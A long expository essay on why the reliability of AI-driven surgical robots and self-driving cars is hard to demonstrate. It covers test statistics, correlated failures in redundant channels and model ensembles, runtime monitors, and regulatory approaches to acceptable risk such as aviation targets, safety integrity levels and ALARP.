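Suppose a robot completes 300 operations without failure at one hospital, with the same camera, the same lighting and the same surgeon preparing each patient. The standard upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. But if those shared conditions make success likely every time, the later operations provide less evidence than the first few. In the extreme case, where every operation repeats the result of the first, 300 successes provide only as much evidence as one, and the upper bound is 95%.

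Test cases can also be easier than real ones. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the gallbladders from their demonstrations because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. They dissected the rest beforehand until both tubes were clearly visible, and a third robotic arm held the tissue still. These choices were reasonable for a training set, but suppose a manufacturer chose test cases the same way, and one patient in ten had abnormal anatomy. A robot that always failed on those patients and never on others would pass every test, then fail in 10% of real operations.

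The SRT-H team tried to make its experiments harder by changing the robot's starting position and adding blood-like dye, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). But a dyed gallbladder doesn't bleed or move as the patient breathes. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another, even for ordinary software.

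In Bayesian inference, an assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability before the test and revises these probabilities afterwards. Few people can justify a probability for every failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to develop conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The assessor then calculates the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

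Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied the method to a nuclear protection system that is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Their assessor allows a 5% chance that successes come in clusters. At first, this doubt barely affects the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit. As the number of tests without a failure grows, confidence rises more slowly than it would without the doubt, peaks, and then falls towards zero.

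A simplified example shows how more successes can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities:

- The system is good, with one failure in 100,000 demands, and the tests are realistic (60%).
- The system is bad, with one failure in 1,000 demands, and the tests are realistic (35%).
- The system is equally bad, but the tests are all easy or the checking software overlooks failures, so it passes almost regardless of how long they run (5%).

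The table compares this assessor with one who is certain that the tests are realistic and gives the bad system the remaining 40%.

| Tests passed without failure | Confidence in the system, with doubt about the tests | Confidence without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 92% | more than 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 82% | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | more than 99.9% |

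Ten thousand successes nearly eliminate the second possibility. But even the good system should fail about ten times in a million realistic tests. If a million tests produce no failures, the most likely explanation is that the tests can't reveal them.

The collapse occurs only if the assessor has ruled out perfect software. If the assessor had assigned five of the 60 percentage points to a system with no faults, confidence after a million passes would be about 50%. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in the same direction. A small shutdown program could conceivably be perfect, but a model that recognises ducts hardly could. After a very long run without failures, the assessor would therefore do better to check the tests than to add more of them, for example by feeding in known failures to see whether the checking software catches them.

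### Deaths on the road

Cars offer much more field evidence than surgical robots because people drive so many miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their rate was that low. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

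Measuring the death rate is harder than putting an upper bound on it. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers need to observe nearly 100 deaths, which takes about 8.8 billion miles of driving at the death rate of human drivers.

Robotaxi companies have since driven much further than a test fleet of 100 cars could. In 2025, researchers at Waymo reported in a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles without a human driver that there were about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence about injuries, though it comes from the company itself. But human drivers would average only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would be consistent with a death rate nearly five times the human one.

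We can reasonably expect cars that cause far fewer serious injuries to cause fewer deaths too, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion, because robotaxis may have a different mix of crashes. A robotaxi doesn't drink or fall asleep, so it may avoid many of the crashes that kill people now, but it could have a rare fault that is unusually deadly. The miles also cover several versions of the software. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the one it removes, so a manufacturer can't automatically apply the safety record of earlier versions to the latest one.

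### Ways to test faster

If most operations are routine, testers can save time by concentrating on the dangerous ones, a method called importance sampling. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has heavy scarring around the duct. In 3,000 ordinary operations, testers would see about three such patients. They could instead run 300 tests on scarred tissue alone. If the robot never fails in those tests, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on scarred patients is below 1%. Since these patients make up a thousandth of the total, scarring would then cause failures in fewer than one operation in 100,000.

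Testers can make this calculation only if they know which conditions are dangerous and how common they are. The 300 tests provide no evidence about patients without scarring, who could have another problem that nobody thought of. Testers would still need about 300,000 ordinary operations to show that the failure rate for those patients is at most one in 100,000. Importance sampling therefore works best when engineers can explain why failures should occur only in the cases they have chosen.

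Simulation can make each test faster, but the total testing time also depends on how often the system receives inputs. Butler and Finelli assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. At that speed, testing would take over a million years for a flight computer that receives ten inputs a second, and 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. A system that acts rarely and can be simulated quickly is therefore much easier to test, but flight computers and surgical robots act all the time. Checking the result of each test can also take longer than running it.

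Computers became much faster after 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that this had made very large simulated tests feasible. The weak point is now the simulation, because the software that generates the tests has to produce realistic cases and the software that judges them has to recognise every failure. If a simulator never models tearing tissue, a billion simulated operations cannot show what a surgical robot does when tissue tears. Doubts about the simulator therefore limit confidence however many runs it completes, just as doubts about the tests do in Salako and Zhao's calculation.

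A third approach uses near misses. Suppose engineers record how close the scissors come to the main bile duct, and find that the distance falls below 4 millimetres in one operation in 10, below 3 in one in 100, and below 2 in one in 1,000. If the pattern continues, the scissors come within 1 millimetre in one operation in 10,000 and touch the duct in one in 100,000. The engineers could estimate these rates from a few thousand operations without seeing an injury.

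The estimate assumes that injuries are more extreme versions of near misses. That may be true when the arm drifts slightly off course. But a robot that mistakes the main duct for the cystic duct will steer straight to it and cut it precisely, perhaps with no near misses beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini saw a basic difference here between software and mechanical parts. Engineers can load a beam beyond its normal stress to learn how much margin it has, but software usually fails on a particular combination of inputs, and testers have no equivalent of a load to increase. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can check such an extrapolation at very low failure rates, because the check would take as long as the test that the extrapolation was supposed to replace.

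### Reports after release

Using a device in hospitals can reveal failures that trials were too small to find. But reports of problems are much harder to interpret than trial results, as the TruDi Navigation System illustrates. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery, close to the eyes, the brain and major arteries. Reuters found that US regulators had received seven reports of malfunctions before the manufacturer added AI to the system, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries afterwards. The manufacturer disputes that the AI caused the injuries.

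Reuters had no figures for how often surgeons used TruDi, so the increase in reports may not mean the device became less safe. If surgeons used the old version in 1,000 operations and the new one in 15,000, the reporting rate would have fallen slightly, from 0.70% to 0.67%. If use stayed the same, the rate rose fourteenfold. Publicity can also prompt hospitals to report problems they would previously have ignored. A report shows only that something went wrong while the device was in use. To find out whether the AI was responsible, investigators would need the system's recordings from the operation and a way to tell what it would have displayed without the AI.

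Recalls are better evidence of a fault, because a manufacturer or regulator has decided that the device needs correcting. A study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 AI-enabled medical devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of the device's authorisation. Testing before release had evidently missed problems that soon appeared in use. The count doesn't give a failure rate, since one recall may concern a wrong label and another a fault in thousands of machines. It also includes only the faults that someone noticed and traced to the device. If a navigation system is wrong by two millimetres and the surgeon blames difficult anatomy, there may be no report.

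## Layers of protection and backups that fail together

Testing can show that a component fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but not that it fails less than once in a billion. Designers therefore try to reach very low failure rates by combining components. Suppose a surgical robot has two separate channels for recognising the cystic duct, and cuts only if both approve the target. Each channel approves the wrong duct once in 1,000 operations. If they fail independently, both will approve the wrong duct in one operation in a million (0.001 × 0.001). Engineers could check each channel's failure rate with about 3,000 failure-free operations, while checking the pair's rate directly would take about 3 million.

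Engineers call this redundancy. It suits physical parts that wear out at random times, but two channels can also fail for the same reason. Smoke from a cauterising tool will cloud the view of both if they share a camera, and an unusual duct may mislead both if they learned from the same images.

### The beta factor

The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause and so disable the other channel too. If each channel fails with probability p per demand, then approximately:

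P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers failures with a common cause, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table gives the results if each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and any common cause disables every channel.

| β | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
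| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, both will fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. A third channel barely helps, because the common cause makes it fail too. Giving the channels different cameras, power supplies and training data would help more.

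For redundant hardware, engineers can estimate β, the fraction of failures that affect all channels at once, by listing what the channels share. They have no comparable list for two learned models. Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently when failure rates are very low.

### Twenty-seven programs

N-version programming takes a vote among the outputs of separately written versions of a program. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

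Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simulated missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

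Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. One program failed 97 times, and on 94 of those inputs a particular program from the other university failed too. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

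Some of the shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem that the specification had described correctly. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They argued that the students in the experiment had used casual methods, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

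In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a vote compares outputs, so what matters is how often versions fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six versions, so its study could not show independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test for independence and rejected it, and one of the critics had worked on it. This is Knight and Leveson's side of the argument. Lyu, one of the original critics, still called the correlation of faults debatable in a later study with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

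In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting made failures much rarer. The average program failed about 700 times in a million, and the average group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once in a million.

### When AI models make the same mistakes

Producing many versions of a program now takes little effort. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A frequent mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

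Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. It helped most with the worst programs. One program failed 10,469 times by itself, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting can mask a fault in one program, but not a fault that most programs in the group share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all five versions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain possible with independent failures. The versions were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which matters because a safety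 backup is most likely to be needed in unusual cases.

Language models often agree on wrong answers as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies had built them. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. The 60% is not a beta factor, because it doesn't measure how often both models fail.

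Adding more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often outvoted it. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that interpret images had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models that forecast events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people.

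None of these experiments involved a robot or a weapon, so they don't provide a beta factor for two systems that recognise ducts. But they make it unsafe to assume that models from different manufacturers fail independently.

### A simple monitor

Designers can instead back up a learned component with one that works very differently. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off without relying on the faulty program. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a general version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the system as long as its behaviour passes a simple monitor's safety checks. If a check fails, a simple backup controller takes over. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the simpler, long-proven control laws of the 747.

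Engineers now call the broader approach runtime assurance. It lets them concentrate their proofs and tests on the monitor and the backup, which may be short programs, rather than on a learned controller with millions of parameters.

Consider a runtime monitor that keeps a robot's scissors out of a protected zone around the main bile duct. The robot might repeat this cycle 100 times a second:

1. Sensors measure the angles of the robot's joints, and a program calculates the position of the scissors' tip.
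2. The learned controller uses the camera image to propose a movement, say 40 millimetres per second towards the zone.
3. The monitor calculates how far the tip would travel before it could stop.
4. If the tip could stop before reaching the zone, the monitor passes the command on. If not, it lowers the speed or hands control to a backup that holds the arm still.
5. The motors carry out the resulting command.

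The stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the braking deceleration. With a delay of 0.02 seconds and a deceleration of 400 mm/s², a tip moving at 40 mm/s needs 2.8 mm to stop. If the tip is 5 mm from the zone, the monitor allows the movement. If the tip is 1 mm away, the monitor cuts the speed to 21 mm/s, the fastest speed from which it could still stop in time.

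The calculation is easy to verify, but the monitor needs the zone's location from another source. If a learned component has misidentified the two ducts, each as the other, the monitor will protect the cystic duct and allow the robot to cut the main one. It also can't detect that the tissue has moved since the zone was drawn, that a joint sensor is wrong or that a nurse loaded another patient's scan. A simple monitor is better at enforcing limits that don't depend on anatomy, such as a maximum speed or force.

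These blind spots limit how much any monitor can help. Suppose the learned controller fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses a tenth of those failures. Even if the monitor stops all the others, the system still fails once in 10,000 demands, about the same as two channels with a beta factor of 10%. The backup also needs a safe state to move to, and there may not be one when a surgical robot has cut halfway through a blood vessel.

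### Monitors that learn

Some researchers train a second model to recognise trouble that simple rules would miss. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* for a robot that steers a guidewire and catheter through the veins of the head. Doctors use this route to place electrodes beside the brain without opening the skull. The team trained the robot's controller in simulation on variations of one set of veins, then tested it on those veins and on another set it had not encountered.

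A separate model, the failure predictor, estimated the probability that the attempt would fail within the next 20 control steps, or just under three seconds. It gave a warning at 50%. In the physical tests, the robot could also automatically pull the guidewire back if the estimate stayed above 80% for six steps in a row.

In simulation, the predictor warned of 205 out of 206 failures, typically about three seconds ahead. It detected at least 99.3% of failures for each combination of route and veins, and it gave false alarms in at most 6.7% of successful attempts. The team then made 20 runs in 3D-printed veins, of which 14 succeeded. The estimated risk rose before failures, but also during successful runs. On the more winding route, it averaged more than 50% for much of the later part of successful runs.

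Robertshaw and colleagues suspect that the guidewire's movement, timing or tracked position differed from the simulation. The physical robot was slower, averaging 85 to 188 seconds per successful run, depending on the route and veins, compared with 10 to 13 seconds in simulation.

The predictor and the controller also relied on the same tracked positions of the guidewire, so a tracking error could cause errors in both. The team acknowledges that the predictor may miss tracking and hardware faults. In this study, "failure" meant not reaching the target, and the team did not measure whether the guidewire would have damaged a vein.

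In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor only on successful demonstrations. It learns how the camera image normally changes after the robot's commands and raises an alarm when the actual image differs too much from the expected one. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it detected 95.6% of 320 failures in four practice tasks, such as picking up a needle, and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful attempts. With a fixed camera, it detected 46.2%.

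Using both cameras hardly helped. The fixed camera caught about two of the 14 failures that the wrist camera had missed. If the two cameras had missed failures independently, the fixed one should have caught six or seven.

On average, the wrist-camera alarms came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That could be soon enough to deal with a slipping needle, but not to stop a cut that takes a fifth of a second. False alarms are also a greater problem in a reliable robot. If a robot failed in one operation in 1,000 and the monitor raised a false alarm in 2.5% of the others, surgeons would get about 25 false alarms for every real failure.

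### Controls before guardrails

AI companies often call the filters and rules around a model "guardrails". Safety researchers at the University of York have argued that AI developers should think instead in terms of the hierarchy of controls, a ranking long used in factories and on building sites to choose protective measures. Measures near the top remove or reduce the hazard, while those near the bottom leave it in place and depend more on people acting correctly.

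| Control | What it does | In gallbladder surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | The surgeon makes the cut, and the robot never holds scissors |
| Substitution | Replaces the hazard with a lesser one | The robot clears tissue with a blunt instrument instead of a blade |
| Engineering controls | Limit the hazard by technical means | A mechanical stop or runtime monitor restricts the scissors |
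| Administrative controls | Rely on rules, training and warnings | The surgeon must confirm the duct before each cut |
| Protective equipment | Shields the person at risk | Nothing a patient could wear would protect the bile duct |

A software guardrail is at best an engineering control. Designers who start by asking which guardrails the robot needs have already accepted that it will hold scissors near the main bile duct. Designers who follow the hierarchy of controls question that decision first. Eliminating the scissors also avoids common-cause failures, because a robot without scissors can't cut the wrong duct even if its duct-recogniser has marked the wrong one.

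But eliminating one hazard can leave people exposed to another. Surgeons sometimes cut the main duct too, so taking the scissors away from the robot makes patients safer only if surgeons make the mistake less often than it does. A well-tested monitor may prevent more injuries than a poorly chosen substitute. Designers can use the hierarchy to decide which options to consider first, but they still have to estimate the risk of each one.

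### Whether more layers cause accidents

Every layer adds parts that can fail or interfere with one another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw (complexity) and spread before anyone can work out what is happening (tight coupling). Adding safety devices to such a system can make it more dangerous. In 1966, a metal plate added as a safety feature to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

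The automatic response in the blood-vessel study, pulling the guidewire back, could cause similar trouble. Robertshaw and colleagues warn that it could prolong the procedure, bring the wire into repeated contact with the vessel wall, or interrupt an attempt that would have recovered by itself. They did no matching runs without the response, so they can't say whether it helped.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley took a more hopeful view. They studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents, such as air traffic control and US aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, give people overlapping duties and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision. They also reward people for reporting mistakes. When a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight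 deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine, the ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found it. The next day, the sailor received a formal commendation.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and concluded that the evidence gave more support to Perrow. Although the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour the Berkeley view, Sagan found a long series of close calls, some of which involved safety measures. In 1968, a bomber was circling near the early-warning radar base at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could check whether the base still existed if contact was lost. The bomber caught fire and crashed nearby with four nuclear bombs on board. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have caused the kind of false alarm that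 the flight was meant to prevent.

Both theories are hard to test. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, and some of those may have been lucky. Perrow's supporters can dismiss any good record by saying that the accident hasn't happened yet. It is also unclear how well lessons from an aircraft carrier apply to a hospital, where a surgical team may use the robot only occasionally. Dietterich, whose work on face recognition dealt with the same problem of rare errors, concludes that people and AI must together function as a high-reliability organisation wherever the risks are high.

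Perrow's argument applies more strongly to layers that have more ways to cause harm. The Therac-20's circuits had few because they could only keep the beam off, while a monitor that moves a wire inside a patient's vein has many more.

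## How much risk is acceptable

Testing, layered safeguards and monitoring cannot eliminate a surgical robot's failures, so somebody has to decide what failure rate is low enough. Aviation regulators set a maximum rate. British safety law requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Many supporters of self-driving cars would accept a machine that is safer than a human driver. For the same robot, the acceptable rates under these approaches can differ by a factor of many thousands.

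### One in a billion

American and European regulators require that any failure condition that could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of an aircraft, occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average. The limits are looser for less severe failures, by a factor of 100 for each step down in severity. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the limit for minor failures.

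| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort for passengers or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

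The one-in-a-billion figure came from the accident record. According to the European regulator's guidance, large passenger aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, so the target applies to each condition separately. A manufacturer that applied it to all of a surgical robot's catastrophic failures combined would set a standard 100 times stricter than aviation's.

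Aircraft have to meet numerical limits on failure rates, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that the design must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. The numerical limits have applied only to hardware, because testing cannot show that software fails so rarely. For software, regulators specify how rigorously a manufacturer must develop and check it. Pai expects regulators to set failure rates for software as well once aircraft contain learned components.

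Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. A learned component looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images. The pilots are already looking out for signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure. After dividing the allowed failure rate among the possible causes, Pai arrives at a limit of about two missed signs in 10,000.

If a single detection were enough to trigger the warning, and the component's misses were independent, the component could miss the sign in almost half of all images and still meet the limit (0.49¹² ≈ 0.0002). If the warning required six detections, the component could miss the sign in about 12% of images. But successive images of a sign look much alike, so the misses are unlikely to be independent. In the worst case, the component misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, and to meet the limit it can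 miss only two images in 10,000. Losing the warning would also no longer be rated a minor failure if pilots came to rely on it and stopped looking for signs.

The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours may be the wrong one for surgery. If an operation takes two hours, that target allows one failure in 500 million operations. Airline passengers are mostly healthy and face little danger if they stay at home, but a patient with kidney cancer faces a great deal of danger without treatment and could be better off with a robot that falls far short of the target.

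### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, railways and many factories use IEC 61508 or standards derived from it. Engineers apply it to individual safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown or a runtime monitor that keeps a robot's cutting tool out of a protected zone. They assign each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
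|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The rates per demand apply to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and those per hour apply to functions that act more often or continuously. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours.

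To choose a safety integrity level (SIL), engineers compare how often harm would occur without the safety function with how often they can tolerate it. Suppose a robot's tool would stray into the protected zone once a year without a monitor, and the hospital can tolerate this once in 2,000 years. The monitor may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. IEC 61508 doesn't supply the 2,000-year figure, so the company has to take it from a regulator or defend its own.

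The level also affects how engineers may build the function. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, which is one more reason to keep the monitor simple and separate from the learned controller.

### What a life-saving measure may cost

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out limits of tolerable risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers. For members of the public on whom others impose the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The HSE regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

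The test comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so the comparison favours safety.

Suppose 200 robots perform a million gallbladder operations over ten years, and one operation in 50,000 ends in death because the robot cuts the wrong duct. The manufacturer therefore expects 20 deaths. A risk of 1 in 50,000 lies between the HSE's limits for the public, although the HSE did not write those limits for patients undergoing treatment. The manufacturer values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly the figure that British government departments use, and considers three measures. Each row of the table assumes that the robots already have the measures above it.

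| Measure | Deaths prevented | Value | Cost | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | 10 | £20 million | £10 million | 0.5 |
| Second camera with its own duct-recogniser | 8 | £16 million | £40 million | 2.5 |
| Second surgeon at every operation | 1 | £2 million | £300 million | 150 |

The manufacturer must install the monitor and can refuse to pay for the second surgeon. The second camera would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it costs more than it is worth, but under ALARP the manufacturer can leave it out only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The HSE has not fixed a ratio for every case, but its guidance mentions factors between 2 and 10, with higher factors for higher risks. The manufacturer would have to add the camera at a factor of 3 but not at a factor of 2.

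The answer can also change if the manufacturer bundles measures together. The monitor and the second camera together cost £50 million, only 1.4 times their £36 million benefit, so the camera would pass even at a factor of 2. Bundling the monitor with the second surgeon would instead make the cheap, effective monitor look unaffordable. It is safer to assess each measure separately.

The failure rate matters even more. If the robots killed three times as many patients as the manufacturer thought, the second camera would prevent 24 deaths and be worth more than it costs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how a wrong rate can also lead engineers to spend money on the wrong part. In its example, a system fails if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third component fails alone. The backup's failure rate is 1 in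 100 and the third component's is 1 in 100,000. If engineers assume that the software practically never fails, they will spend their money on the third component. But if the software also fails at a rate of 1 in 100, then even if their failures are independent, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the third component's rate.

### Better than the average surgeon

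Neither a fixed target nor ALARP takes much account of how well people do the job now. For kidney tumours, surgeons usually try to remove the tumour with a thin layer of healthy tissue around it and save the rest of the kidney. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, cite studies in which cancer remained at the edge of the cut (a "positive margin") in 5.5% of operations, and 18.7% of patients had complications. A robot could improve on these results while failing millions of times more often than aviation allows. The case for using such a robot goes roughly as follows:

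1. Surgeons do this operation now, and some patients come to harm.
2. The robot harms patients less often than the average surgeon.
3. Replacing surgeons with the robot would therefore reduce the total harm.
4. Hospitals should choose whichever option does less harm in total.
5. So hospitals should start using the robot now, even though it will sometimes fail.

Kalra and Groves (2017) argued in *The Enemy of Good* that more people would die if self-driving cars were kept off the road until they were nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and in many the long-term difference was more than half a million American lives. One reason is that the cars may improve faster once they are on the road, because developers can learn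 from them.

The average driver is a low standard for a self-driving car. About 30% of American road deaths occur in crashes that involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles (an assumed figure), everyone else has a death rate per mile about 29% below the average. A car that is 10% safer than average would then be about 26% more dangerous than a sober driver. It would save lives if it replaced drivers at random, but a sober driver who switched to it would face a higher risk of death.

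Averages hide similar differences among surgeons. Suppose half of kidney patients go to specialists who leave cancer behind in 2% of operations, and the other half go to surgeons who do so in 9%. The average is 5.5%. A robot with a rate of 4% would help the second group but double the risk for the first. A hospital should also consider alternatives besides an unaided surgeon. Kilmer's robot maps tumours that healthy tissue hides from the camera, with an average error of about 2 millimetres in locating the tumour's centre. A surgeon might use the same map. If surgeons with the map left cancer behind in 3% of operations, replacing them with the robot would do more harm than giving them the map.

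The robot's rate of positive margins is still unknown. It has removed eight tumours with clean margins, all from hydrogel kidney models. A surgeon with the average rate of 5.5% would also get eight clean margins in a row 64% of the time. The robot would need 53 clean margins in a row in real patients to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 5.5%. The 18.7% complication rate can't be compared with the robot's results yet, because it covers the whole procedure, including opening the abdomen, clamping the blood vessels and repairing the kidney, while the robot only cut out the tumour.

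Measuring only one outcome can also make a robot look better than it is. Kilmer's team aimed for a 6-millimetre layer of healthy tissue. Doubling that layer would probably mean the robot left cancer behind less often but removed more working kidney, so a fair trial would have to measure kidney function too.

Even if an AI system reduces total harm, it may shift harm from one group to another. Suppose self-driving cars reduced deaths inside cars in a city from 80 to 50 a year but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrians would be in more danger. This is less of a problem in surgery, where the patient who might benefit from a robot is also the one it might injure.

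The third premise compares expected harm, so it doesn't account for whether failures come one at a time or all at once. The HSE has a separate limit for large accidents and regards one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A death isn't obviously worse because others died on the same day, but the same number of failures could cause more deaths if a shared fault stopped every robot on one day and left hospitals short of surgeons. People could also lose skills they would need that day if robots had been doing the work for years.

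Early release can also backfire. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. If an early accident delays the technology for long enough, releasing it sooner could cause more deaths than it prevents. Hospitals also have options between waiting and replacing every surgeon. They could start with patients whose only alternative is a surgeon who rarely does the operation, and offer the robot to others as evidence accumulates.

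### Who may impose a risk

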